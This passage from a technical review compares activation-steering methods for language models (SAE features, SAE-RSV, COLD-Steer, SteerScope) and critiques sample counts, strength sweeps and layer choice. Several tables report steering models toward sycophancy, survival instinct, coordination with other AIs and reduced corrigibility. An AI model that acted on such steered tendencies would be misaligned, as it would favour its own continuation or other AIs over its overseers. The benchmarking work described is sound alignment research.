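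Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's LoRA result on several forums, but below prompting. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features, using their Neuronpedia labels, and got scores similar to the original AxBench scores. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the new labels and features, not from a more lenient test.

Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so selecting features by activation worked well here, although it had failed for SAE-A. One likely reason is that SAE-A needed a feature for every concept on the list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 clearest matches. Their tags are also simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, which raised the scores for prompting too. The LoRA result they compare with comes from AxBench's harder concepts. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage"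 to the model and recommend it more for research than for production.

### Combining SAE features with supervised vectors

Other researchers use SAE features to improve a steering vector computed from labelled data. One way to do this is to run a difference-in-means vector through the encoder and keep the relevant features. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that such a decomposition can mislead, partly because feature values can't be negative. If a feature has the value 3 in negative examples and 0 in positive ones, the difference is −3, which the encoder can't represent.

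Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, avoid this by encoding the positive and negative examples separately and subtracting afterwards. Their method, SAE-RSV, starts from a CAA vector built on only 50 pairs. GPT-4o-mini reads the descriptions of the features that are more active in the positive examples and decides which are irrelevant to the behaviour. The method then searches the rest of the SAE for features with descriptions similar to the relevant ones. The final vector is

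v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

where v_noise combines the directions of the irrelevant features and v_useful averages those of the newly found ones. By GPT-4o-mini's judgement, over 93% of the features in the original vectors were noise, and the vectors captured only 42% of the relevant features.

The next table gives the share of 50 open-ended answers in which Llama 3 8B Instruct showed each behaviour.

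| Behaviour | Unsteered | CAA | LoRA | SAE-RSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Corrigibility | 88% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| Hallucination | 2% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Short-term reward | 24% | 34% | 38% | 44% |
| Survival instinct | 72% | 78% | 80% | 88% |

SAE-RSV came first on all five behaviours. Individual gaps are small in absolute terms. For example, it beat LoRA on corrigibility by two answers. Wang and colleagues tuned the three strengths and the number of added features separately for each behaviour, so SAE-RSV had more settings than CAA. Their "prompting" baseline was the generic instruction "You are a helpful assistant", so the experiment doesn't show how SAE-RSV compares with a prompt that asks for the behaviour.

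An earlier hybrid, SAE-TS, measures how steering changes SAE features and uses the results to build a vector for a chosen feature. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) also describes a variant that learns to convert decoder directions into better steering vectors. Both versions treat a feature's own direction as a starting point rather than the best way to produce the feature's concept. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a small SAE on steering vectors instead of activations, so that each vector becomes a sum of a few shared components.

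### SAE steering in 2026

Later work supports the view that choosing the feature is a large part of the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several methods that rank features by how closely their activations track a behaviour, and found that the top-ranked features were not the best for steering. SAEs often split one concept across several features, and the paper found that adding these related features can help.

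Some features barely steer the model at any reasonable strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first selected features that were more active on task prompts and had some measurable effect on the output. Even so, the share that never reached the paper's steering threshold ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to 46% at layer 36. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that output features are concentrated in later layers. Differences in how the edits were scaled may explain this. Activations tend to grow through the network, so a fixed range of strengths produces relatively weaker edits in later layers. Arad and colleagues instead scaled their edits to the feature activations on each prompt.

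SteerScope, by Yang and colleagues, is the broadest retest. It used new training data and one strength per method instead of one per concept. The table gives the gain in overall score over the unsteered model on English instructions, for 50 text concepts at layer 20. The random control is a difference-in-means vector built from shuffled labels.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.844 | 1.028 |
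| Difference-in-means | 0.219 | 0.346 |
| SAE | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| SAE-A | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| Random control | −0.006 | 0.027 |

Choosing one strength for all concepts may hurt SAEs, since features differ so much in how hard they are to steer with. But difference-in-means had the same restriction and gained three to four times as much. In a separate test with 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, difference-in-means gained only 0.027 on the 2B model, the same as the SAE. On the 9B model it still gained clearly more, 0.209 compared with the SAE's 0.071.

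Yang and colleagues didn't select features by output score or relabel them, so their results apply only to features chosen by automatic label or by detection accuracy. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to fix a list of concepts, search the whole SAE for the best feature for each one, and include the failures in the average. They would also need to test the labelled methods with the same judge and instructions. Neither Arad and colleagues nor Jørgensen and Hansen ran that test.

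## Giving each method the same examples

SAE features and labelled methods are hard to compare partly because they start from different information about the target concept. Labelled methods can differ in this way too, even when a paper reports that each one received 50 examples. The experimenters may have drawn a different 50 for each method, so that only the number matched. They may have given every method the same 50 texts. Or they may have made sure that every method had the same information about the target.

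### What a matched count leaves out

Steering vectors computed from the same number of examples can differ greatly in effectiveness. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) drew 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers from each of seven safety datasets and computed a difference-in-means vector from each draw. Some of these vectors were much better than others at changing whether a model refused. If two methods had been given different datasets of this size, the data alone could have explained the gap between their results.

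The choice between counting pairs and counting single examples also matters, because positive-only methods use only half of each pair. For some methods, the number of examples is part of the definition. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the number of contrast examples among the main differences between steering algorithms. Giving activation addition 50 pairs, for example, would make it close to CAA.

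Feng and colleagues tried to use the same texts for every method. They built at most 1,000 pairs per task, following the same procedure for AUSteer and all the methods they compared it with. However, they took some of the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so those comparisons are exact only if those papers used the same pairs.

Methods can get different information even from the same texts. The methods that Yang and colleagues tested in SteerScope use each concept's pairs differently, and some also receive a written description of the concept.

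| Method | Examples it learns from | Written description |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, RePS | Positive and negative answers | None |
| LoRA, LoReFT, full fine-tuning | Positive answers only | None |
| A-PSR, S-PSR | Positive and negative answers | Instruction written by a language model |
| HyperSteer, FLAS | Answers for many concepts | Concept description |
| Prompting | None | Instruction written by a language model |

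A short description can give a method as much information as many examples. Ten answers that mention C++ might be examples of programming, technical writing or C++ itself, and a description makes clear which one the experimenter means. Examples may be more informative than a description for a tone of voice that is hard to put into words.

The amount of information per example also varies. Sharma and Trivedi used 50 examples in most of their tests but only 10 when they steered a model toward the survey answers of demographic groups. They reasoned that a question with several rejected options is more informative than a question with only one.

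The purpose of the comparison determines how strictly to match the information each method receives. An operator choosing a method wants to know what each can do with everything available, so each should receive all the pairs and descriptions. A researcher testing whether one form of edit is better than another should give both the same texts, and give the description to both or neither.

### How experimenters build pairs

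Multiple-choice letters give the most tightly controlled pairs, but they may work less well for steering ordinary text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that earlier work found only limited transfer from letter-based vectors to open-ended answers, but didn't build vectors from open-ended answers for comparison.

Another way is to have a language model answer each question twice under opposite instructions. If the instructions stay in the text while the experimenter records activations, the difference between them becomes part of the steering vector.

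Yang and colleagues generated their pairs this way, using templates from AxBench. With the positive template, they told the model to bring in the concept even if the answer wasn't fully coherent, and with the negative template, they told it to respond to the instruction naturally. The paired responses may therefore differ in coherence as well as in the concept, which might explain some of the loss of relevance in steered answers.

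Experimenters can also edit an existing text. In an example from Sharma and Trivedi, a sentence that calls a woman naturally emotional at work becomes one about a professional who keeps her composure. The edit removes the stereotype, but it also removes the word "woman" and replaces emotion with calm.

For tasks with known answers, an experimenter can choose a wrong answer as the negative example. Feng and colleagues chose wrong answers at random for commonsense questions. For mathematics, they used a sentence encoder, a network that measures similarity in meaning, to find the wrong answer closest to the correct one. When they applied this stricter rule to all their tasks, AUSteer's average accuracy on Llama 2 7B Chat barely changed, from 61.3% to 61.5%. They didn't rebuild the example pairs for the other methods, which might have been more sensitive to the change.

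### COLD-Steer and its 50-example tests

Sharma and Trivedi designed COLD-Steer for settings with only a few dozen examples. Fine-tuning on those examples would change the model's weights and therefore its activations on the next prompt. COLD-Steer estimates how one step of gradient descent would change the activations, then adds that change to them directly.

The more accurate version, COLD-FD, works in four steps.

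1. Compute the loss on each example and average the gradients with respect to the model's weights. Call the average g.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the activation h at the chosen layer.
3. Run it again with the weights θ moved a very small distance along g.
4. Scale up the resulting change in the activation, reverse its sign and add it to h.

As a formula, the edit is

h ← h − (η/ε) × [h(θ + εg) − h(θ)]

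Here ε is one millionth, and η, the size of the imitated gradient step, is the steering strength. The minus sign is there because the gradient points toward higher loss.

Suppose a model has one weight, w = 2, and its activation is w times the input. The average gradient is −3, so a step with η = 0.1 would raise w to 2.3. For an input of 4, this would change the activation from 8 to 9.2. With ε = 0.001, COLD-FD moves w to 1.997, which lowers the activation by 0.012, and multiplies that change by −100 to get the same shift of 1.2. For an input of 1, the shift is 0.3, so the edit depends on the prompt.

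The simpler version, COLD-Kernel, averages the gradients with respect to the activations instead of the weights, and adds the same vector for every prompt. Both versions can learn from pairs, using a preference loss, or from positive examples alone, using the language-modelling loss.

Sharma and Trivedi tested the methods on the CAA multiple-choice questions, using 50 randomly drawn examples. The next table gives the share of questions on which Llama 2 7B Chat favoured the target answer. Difference-in-means and the trained vector used pairs.

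| Behaviour | Unsteered | 10 examples in prompt | Difference-in-means | Trained vector | COLD-FD, pairs | COLD-FD, positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 28% | 56% | 52% | 48% | 90% | 90% |
| Corrigibility | 62% | 44% | 82% | 62% | 86% | 74% |
| Hallucination | 70% | 46% | 86% | 70% | 96% | 80% |
| Short-term reward | 76% | 52% | 76% | 78% | 60% | 76% |
| Refusal | 62% | 72% | 74% | 72% | 98% | 78% |
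| Survival instinct | 58% | 60% | 54% | 72% | 72% | 76% |
| Sycophancy | 80% | 62% | 80% | 82% | 86% | 78% |
| Average | 62% | 56% | 72% | 69% | 84% | 79% |

COLD-FD had the highest average by a wide margin. Its average was 5 points lower without the negative answers. But on the base version of Llama 2 7B, COLD-Kernel did better without them, averaging 70% with positive examples alone and 55% with pairs. The change in loss function may explain this, so neither result isolates the effect of the negative answers.

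The gains didn't carry over reliably to open-ended text. COLD-FD raised the share of answers that refused on Llama 2 7B Chat from 62% to 98%, but the LLM judge's refusal score for open-ended answers rose only from 4.88 to 4.92 out of 10. On Qwen 2.5 7B, COLD-FD raised corrigibility on multiple-choice questions from 38% to 98% but lowered the open-ended score from 6.54 to 2.28. Sharma and Trivedi attribute the low open-ended scores to the examples, which were all multiple-choice questions.

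The reverse test used full answers as examples and multiple-choice questions for scoring. Most methods had little effect. On power-seeking, difference-in-means raised Llama 2 7B Chat's score from 60% to 71%, while COLD-FD lowered it to 49%. The format of the examples can therefore favour one method even when every method gets the same ones.

### Was the 50-example comparison fair?

The few-shot prompting baseline on Llama 2 had only 10 examples in its prompt because 50 didn't fit in the context window, the maximum length of text the model can process. This is a real limitation of few-shot prompting on this model, but it means the comparison doesn't show whether COLD-Steer makes better use of the same examples than a prompt does. Qwen 2.5 7B has a much longer context window that could have fit all 50, but the paper reports no few-shot prompting result for it.

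The trained baselines had a different disadvantage, because Sharma and Trivedi tuned them less. For the training-free methods, they searched three strengths and four layers on held-out questions, then settled on a strength of 1 and a choice of two layers. For the trained baselines, they also chose the better layer, but fixed the training at two passes through the data, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of eight.

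With 50 examples, these settings allow only about 14 updates. The training algorithm, Adam, changes each number in the vector by roughly the learning rate, 0.001, per update. A vector of 4,096 numbers that starts at zero could therefore reach a length of at most about 14 × 0.001 × √4,096, or 0.9. The successful trained vectors on Gemma 2 had lengths of 20 to 30. Gemma 2 is a different model, but the gap suggests that the baseline stopped training much too early.

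Im and Li found the same problem in a small constructed example, where training on few samples produced a vector that pointed in roughly the right direction but was far too short. A larger strength might have corrected this, but the paper reports a search over strengths only for difference-in-means and both COLD methods, not for the trained vectors. The trained baseline may have lost because it had too few updates, rather than because 50 examples contain too little information for training.

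COLD-FD needed careful tuning. On base Llama 2 7B, its accuracy on hallucination was 48% at strength 0.5, 78% at strength 1 and 50% at strength 2, compared with 68% for the unsteered model. Someone with 50 examples and no other labelled data would have had trouble finding the one strength that improved accuracy.

A sample count should include the examples used for tuning. Feng and colleagues showed that 100 validation examples were enough to choose AUSteer's settings on Llama 2 7B Chat, with an average accuracy of 61.0% compared with 61.3% after a full search. Another 100 examples is a small addition for a method built on 1,000 pairs, but it would triple the labelled data for a method that builds its edit from 50 examples.

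Sharma and Trivedi claim that COLD-Steer needs up to 50 times fewer examples than the best baseline. They also found that its accuracy on base Llama 2 7B stayed mostly flat as they varied the number of examples, which they interpret as robustness. But accuracy would also stay flat if the method had no effect, and with pairs, COLD-FD left that model's scores for coordination, corrigibility and sycophancy exactly the same as without steering.

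### How much each method loses with less data

SteerScope measures sample efficiency, the share of a method's full effect that survives when it has fewer examples. Yang and colleagues count individual labelled answers, which they call rows, so 72 pairs make 144 rows. They built each method's edit from 6, 12, 36, 72 and 144 rows per concept and computed

efficiency(n) = 100 × (gain with n rows) / (gain with 144 rows)

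The gain is the improvement in overall score over the unsteered model, averaged over 50 concepts with ten prompts each. The steering strength stays at the value that worked best with the full data. Yang and colleagues leave out methods whose gain with the full data is below 0.1, because dividing by a small number would make the ratio unstable.

On Gemma 2 9B, HyperSteer and difference-in-means performed well with only a few rows per concept, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more data. HyperSteer's training is shared across concepts, so six rows for each of 50 concepts give it at least 300 rows in total, which helps explain its result.

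A method with high efficiency can still work poorly with little data. If one method gains 0.24 with 12 rows and 0.30 with all 144, its efficiency is 80%. Another method that gains 0.50 and 1.00 has an efficiency of 50%, but it gains about twice as much with 12 rows.

Yang and colleagues ran their separate 24-row test with five random draws of examples. The next table compares the gains from that test with gains from the full data on English instructions.

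| Method | 2B, 24 rows | 2B, 144 rows | 9B, 24 rows | 9B, 144 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.785 | 0.844 | 1.062 | 1.028 |
| A-PSR | 0.628 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 1.180 |
| LoReFT | 0.534 | 0.877 | 0.587 | 0.917 |
| LoRA | 0.392 | 0.798 | 0.095 | 0.690 |
| HyperSteer | 0.251 | 0.584 | 0.714 | 0.913 |
| RePS | 0.202 | 0.633 | 0.583 | 0.879 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.103 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.576 |
| FLAS | 0.053 | 0.615 | 0.171 | 0.854 |
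| Difference-in-means | 0.027 | 0.219 | 0.209 | 0.346 |

The two tests used different prompts, concepts and decoding, so small gaps between the columns mean little. Prompting uses no rows, yet its scores still differ by 0.03 to 0.06, which suggests roughly how large a gap the differences in setup alone can produce.

The number of rows changed some rankings. On the 9B model, difference-in-means beat LoRA and FLAS with 24 rows, but with 144 rows both gained at least about twice as much as it did. However, several learned interventions were already far ahead with 24 rows. LoReFT beat difference-in-means on both models, even though LoReFT learns only from the positive half of the data and gets no description. Its lead may come partly from editing four layers instead of one.

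The 2B results also suggest that difference-in-means isn't always data-efficient. With 24 rows, it achieved about an eighth of its full-data gain on the 2B model, compared with three fifths on the 9B model.

### Sensitivity to the choice of examples

The five draws also show how much results depend on which examples a method receives. For each concept, Yang and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the gain across draws, then averaged over concepts to get what they call sample sensitivity. They used greedy decoding here so that random variation in the generated text wouldn't count as variation between draws.

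On the 2B model, sensitivity was 0.119 for A-PSR, 0.124 for LoReFT and 0.039 for difference-in-means. Difference-in-means varied the least, but its average gain was only 0.027. The shuffled-label control had a sensitivity of 0.034, so most of the variation in difference-in-means could be noise unrelated to the concept. A-PSR varied much less than difference-in-means relative to its gain.

Sensitivity to the draw of examples matters most in studies with few behaviours. If draws affect each concept independently, a standard deviation of 0.12 per concept falls to about 0.017 in an average over 50 concepts. In a study of one behaviour, it stays at 0.12, which is larger than many improvements that papers report.

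### One budget or a full learning curve

Comparing methods on one fixed number of examples takes little compute, is easy to explain and is close to an operator's situation. Someone with 50 labelled examples wants to know which method works best with 50. Measuring five sizes takes roughly five times as many training runs, and that person may learn little of use from the extra results.

The number of examples chosen for a comparison can affect which method performs best. A small number tends to favour averaging, but once the average is stable, more examples mainly help the trained methods. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gave the rival method Curveball 256 examples, although Curveball's developers had used 1,500 to 2,000, and acknowledges that this may have put Curveball at a disadvantage.

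Several papers have measured where the benefit of more data levels off.

- Braun compared difference-in-means vectors from random subsets with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the similarity somewhat.
- In *VSPO* (2026), a vector for expertise improved quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and only slightly after that.
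- *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steered reasoning models that often failed to finish their answers after researchers had removed many of their weights. Fifty examples per class worked about as well as 100 or the full set. On one coding test, the share of finished answers was 53 to 58% at every sample size, compared with 34% without steering.
- AUSteer needed more. Feng and colleagues found that 300 to 500 pairs gave about the same accuracy as 1,000.

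A budget of 50 pairs may be plenty for one task and too little for another, even with the same kind of method. A learning curve shows this, as well as the number of pairs at which one method overtakes another.

Learning curves can also mislead if the settings stay fixed while the amount of data changes. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of contrastive examples and tested strengths from 1 to 10 at each size. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving at higher strengths. SteerScope chooses each method's strength using the full data, so methods with adjustable strength, such as difference-in-means, may look worse with 6 or 24 rows than they would if the strength were chosen for that amount of data.

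Training length causes a similar distortion. In SteerScope, ReFT-r1 trains on batches of six rows for three passes through the data. If these settings stayed the same at every dataset size, ReFT-r1 made 72 updates with 144 rows and three with six rows. A-PSR trains on one example at a time for 15 passes, so 12 examples give it 180 updates. A method that seems to need more data may therefore partly need more training.

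The curve would be fairest if strength and training length were retuned at each size, with the same limit on tuning for every method. If that takes too much compute, two well-tuned sizes, such as 10 and 150 pairs, are probably more informative than five sizes with settings chosen for the largest. The results should include the gains themselves as well as the percentage each method retains.

### Repeated draws and shared pairs

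When each method gets only a few examples, a single draw of examples isn't enough. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* found that training on one example can produce a vector that works on many inputs, but success varies greatly with the example. Sharma and Trivedi used three random seeds for their 50-example tests and report standard deviations below 2 percentage points. Those deviations don't include the uncertainty from the test questions. If each behaviour has 50 test questions, as in the original CAA tests, a gap of 4 percentage points is a difference of only two questions.

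Every method should receive the same draws of examples. Suppose method A scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 on three draws, and method B scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. If the methods had used separate draws, the 0.1 gap between their averages would look like chance, because each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. With shared draws, the scores can be compared draw by draw, and A is ahead by 0.1 every time.

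A published set of pairs would let researchers reuse the same samples in later papers instead of copying scores obtained with other data. It should include the exact subsets, any written descriptions or prompts, and separate validation and test questions. The questions also need to be checked for overlap. *Kernelized Activation Steering* removed duplicates from the CAA data it used, along with any examples that also appeared in the test set, then set aside 50 questions for validation. Ideally, the larger subsets would contain the smaller ones, so that a learning curve shows the effect of adding examples, not replacing them.

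## Choosing the layer, strength and token position

Two methods that learn from the same examples can still end up with very different settings. An experimenter has to choose a layer, a strength and which tokens to edit, and usually tries many combinations before reporting one.

### Matching the size of the edit

A strength of 1 can be a large edit for one method and a tiny one for another. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, searched for the best strength for several methods on multiple-choice questions. On Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, they chose 1 for CAA and 20 for PCA. These strengths probably differ because CAA keeps the natural length of the average difference, while a principal component normally has length 1.

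One way to put vectors on a common scale is to express the edit as a share of the residual stream's length, or norm. If R is the average length of the activations at the chosen layer and s is the desired share, then

α = sR / ‖v‖

Suppose R is 200 and the experimenter wants an edit of 10%, which is a length of 20.

| Vector | Length | Edit at α = 1 | α for a 10% edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component | 1 | 0.5% of R | 20 |
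| Difference-in-means | 8 | 4% of R | 2.5 |
| Trained vector | 25 | 12.5% of R | 0.8 |

At α = 1, the trained vector's edit is 25 times as long as the principal component's. After rescaling, all three edits have length 20, so any remaining difference in their effects comes from their directions.

R, the typical activation length, has to come from the layer being edited, because activations tend to grow through the network. If R is 100 at layer 10 and 400 at layer 30, an edit of length 20 is a 20% change at layer 10 and a 5% change at layer 30. Lengths also vary between tokens. The edit h ← h + s‖h‖v/‖v‖ gives every token the same percentage change, but the length of the added vector then differs from token to token.

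In AxBench, Wu and colleagues scale most of their vectors to length 1, then multiply each by a steering factor and by the highest value its direction reaches on a set of test texts. If that value is 60, a factor of 0.5 adds a vector of length 30. This ties the strength to the direction's natural range, but the edits still differ in size. At the same factor, a direction with a highest value of 15 gets a vector of length 7.5.

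Edits of equal size can have different effects. A 10% edit along a direction that later layers barely respond to does almost nothing. Matching sizes is therefore a good way to test whether one direction is better than another, but when complete methods are compared, the size should still be tuned for each one.

### Sweeps and lucky settings

The usual way to find an operating point is a sweep, which tests every combination of several layers and strengths. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, November 2026) reports a typical sweep of 22 layers and five strengths (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10), or 110 runs for each behaviour and model. In its tests on open-ended text, each validation run produced 32 answers, and an LLM judge scored every answer for both the behaviour and fluency. One sweep therefore required 3,520 answers and 7,040 scores.

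The right range of strengths to test depends on the layer. At the earlier layers tested in AxBench, increasing the strength made the target concept more prominent up to a point, then less prominent. At the later layers, the concept kept becoming more prominent over most of the range. A grid of strengths that includes the peak at one layer may therefore end before the peak at another.

Sweeps inflate results when experimenters report the best setting's score on the same questions they used to pick it. Suppose steering has no effect, and at every setting the model has a 50% chance of giving the target answer to each of 50 questions. The scores would then have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the scores at different settings are independent, the best of five will be about 58% on average, the best of 14 about 62%, and the best of 110 about 68%. On new questions, the winning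 setting would average 50%.

In practice, the scores of different settings aren't independent, because the settings are tested on the same questions and neighbouring layers behave alike, so the inflation is usually smaller than this. But a method with more settings still has more chances to score well by luck. The standard remedy is to choose the setting on validation data and report its score on separate test data. This removes the inflation, although the experimenter can still choose a poor setting if the validation set is small.

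Another option is to learn the strength, α, together with the vector, as Bao and colleagues do. They point out that searching for the strength of each vector requires hundreds of generated answers. They instead search once for each model and layer, using three development concepts to tune the learning rates and starting values, which they then reuse for every new vector. With the language-modelling loss at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, vectors with learned strengths scored 0.736 on AxBench, compared with 0.663 for vectors whose strengths came from a search. With a preference loss, the two approaches were nearly equal on both Gemma 2 models.

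### Three rules for choosing a strength

Three benchmarks use different rules to choose the strength at which they evaluate a method.

| | AxBench | SteerScope | FaithSteer-BENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strength for | Each method and concept | Each method | Each method, across datasets |
| Data for choosing it | Five of the concept's ten instructions | All English evaluation prompts | Separate calibration questions |
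| Quantity maximised | Combined concept, relevance and fluency score | The same combined score | Probability of the target answer |
| Data for the reported score | The other five instructions | Includes the prompts used for choosing | Separate test questions |

AxBench's rule favors methods with an adjustable strength the most, because it sets the strength separately for each concept, and some concepts may need a much stronger edit than others. Using different instructions to choose the strength and to score the method prevents lucky settings from inflating the score, but five answers are too few to choose reliably among 14 strengths. Some of the chosen strengths will be poor, which lowers the scores of methods that are sensitive to strength.

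Yang and colleagues choose one strength per method in SteerScope and use it to test other languages and smaller training sets. They acknowledge that choosing it on the full evaluation set may make results somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because they choose only once per method, using a large amount of data. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, an average over 5,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.01. Even with 14 independent settings, luck would add only about 0.02 to the best score. By contrast, choosing a strength for each concept from the same ten answers that determine its final score could add about 0.4. SteerScope's main comparison also partly avoids the problem by plotting each method's results at every strength.

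FaithSteer-BENCH is meant to imitate deployment, where an operator sets the strength once without changing it later. Ding and colleagues calibrate each method's strength on held-out questions from several datasets, then keep it fixed for all later tests, including those with reworded and encoded questions. They rank strengths by a fixed quantile of the scores across datasets. A low quantile favors strengths that work on nearly every dataset over those that work very well on a few.

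When two strengths are nearly tied, Ding and colleagues prefer one in a stable region. For example, a strength that scores 0.79 between neighbours at 0.78 and 0.77 is a safer choice than one that scores 0.80 between neighbours at 0.55 and 0.50. However, their formal rule maximises only the probability of the target answer. The benchmark later tests whether steering has damaged general abilities, and a method can fail at its calibrated strength even if a slightly weaker edit would have passed.

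### Choosing a layer with d′

The discriminability index, d′, is a quick way to predict which layers will work well. It measures how far apart the positive and negative training activations are along the difference-in-means direction, relative to their spread. Braun and colleagues define it as

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average positions of the two classes along that direction, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances.

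The four pairs used earlier to illustrate difference-in-means give a steering vector of (2, 0), so an activation's position along that vector is just its first number.

- The negative activations lie at 0, 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25.
- The positive ones lie at 2, 3, 3 and 2, with an average of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25.
- Therefore d′ = |2.5 − 0.5| / √0.25 = 2/0.5 = 4.

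At another layer, the positions might be 0, 4, 0 and 4 for the negative class and 5, 9, 9 and 5 for the positive class. The averages are 5 apart instead of 2, but both variances are 4, so d′ is only 5/2 = 2.5. Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change d′, so it can be used to compare layers whose activations have different lengths.

Dividing by the spread may matter a great deal. Braun measured separation with d′ and found that steering works better on well-separated datasets, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no meaningful relationship between the raw size of the positive–negative difference and steering quality over 50 behaviours. The two studies tested different behaviours, though, so the spread may not be the only reason their results differ.

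Hundia and colleagues used d′ to choose layers instead of datasets. They steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B toward five of the CAA behaviours, with 300 training, 50 validation and 50 test questions for each. They computed d′ from the activations already recorded for the steering vector, so ranking the layers took no extra runs of the model. They then tried all five strengths at only the highest-ranked layer, or at the top three, and measured

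share of gain recovered = (selected accuracy − unsteered accuracy) / (best accuracy − unsteered accuracy)

where the best accuracy comes from the setting that won the full sweep on validation data. The top layer recovered a median of 83% of the gain with five runs instead of 110. The top three recovered 97% with 15 runs.

Despite those medians, choosing layers by d′ sometimes failed. On hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B gave the target answer 36% of the time without steering, 48% at the top layer, 66% with the top three and 80% after the full sweep. The top layer recovered only 27% of the full sweep's gain. Hundia and colleagues didn't compare d′ with always using a middle layer or with trying three random layers, so it's uncertain how much d′ itself contributes.

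A layer can separate the two classes well without being a good place to steer. On Gemma 2 2B, Wu and colleagues found that difference-in-means detected concepts almost equally well at layers 10 and 20 (scores of 0.948 and 0.946), but its steering score was about two-thirds higher at layer 10. Like d′, the detection scores measure separation, and a researcher using them to choose a layer would have had no reason to prefer layer 10.

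### Where to record the activations

Full answers have no obvious place to record activations, unlike multiple-choice questions, which have the answer letter. Hundia and colleagues had each model answer every prompt under two opposite instructions, then built difference-in-means vectors in three ways.

- They averaged the activations over all tokens of the answer, after removing the instruction.
- They used the final token of the answer, also without the instruction. This token comes after the whole answer, so its activation could in principle summarise it.
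- They used the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer. Here the instruction had to stay, since the two prompts would otherwise be identical.

Very strong steering can produce nonsense, which the judge scoring the answers may mistake for hallucination. Hundia and colleagues therefore excluded any setting where more than a few of the 32 steered answers were not fluent.

The table shows scores from 0 to 1, averaged over the five behaviours and three models, with the median share of the gain recovered in brackets. The multiple-choice row shows accuracy instead.

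| Activations recorded at | Unsteered | Top layer, 5 runs | Top three, 15 runs | Full sweep, 110 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.78 (83%) | 0.82 (97%) | 0.86 |
| All answer tokens, averaged | 0.35 | 0.81 (89%) | 0.85 (100%) | 0.89 |
| Last prompt token | 0.35 | 0.80 (80%) | 0.89 (99%) | 0.95 |
| Last answer token | 0.35 | 0.54 (33%) | 0.61 (90%) | 0.71 |

Hundia and colleagues conclude that d′ is most reliable with averaged answer tokens. Averaging did give the highest share recovered, but the last prompt token gave higher scores with 15 or more runs because its best layers worked better. The last answer token was the worst choice for every number of runs.

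Hundia and colleagues also tested whether an activation's position along the line between the two class averages could show if steering had worked on an individual answer. They ran the unsteered model on the steered answer and checked which side of the midpoint the activation was on. This agreed almost perfectly with the model's actual choice for the three multiple-choice behaviours with a high d′ (roughly 5 to 10), but did little better than chance for the other two (about 1.7 to 2.5). In open-ended text, the results varied widely between behaviours and models, so this check can't replace a judge.

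### Where to apply the vector

Experimenters can add a vector at every token, only in the prompt, only in the answer, or at a few selected tokens. Hundia and colleagues ended their multiple-choice prompts with an opening bracket and steered at that token, just before the model chose a letter. In SteerScope, ReFT-r1 edits every token except the start-of-text marker, while LoReFT edits only the first five and last five tokens of the prompt.

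Two methods whose vectors have the same length can still apply different amounts of steering in total, because they may edit different numbers of tokens. With a 20-token prompt and a 100-token answer, a method that edits every token adds its vector about 120 times, while one that edits only four prompt tokens adds it four times.

Steering only the prompt tokens can still affect a long answer, because the model attends to their altered activations throughout generation. Bao and colleagues tested this with trained vectors on ten concepts per model. The table gives the overall AxBench score, followed by the score for the concept alone, both on a scale from 0 to 2.

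| Tokens edited | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |

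On all three models, editing the whole prompt made the concept appear most in the output but gave the lowest overall score. The best overall score came from editing two tokens at each end of the prompt. But each number is the best result from a search over training settings, and the two numbers in a table cell can come from different settings.

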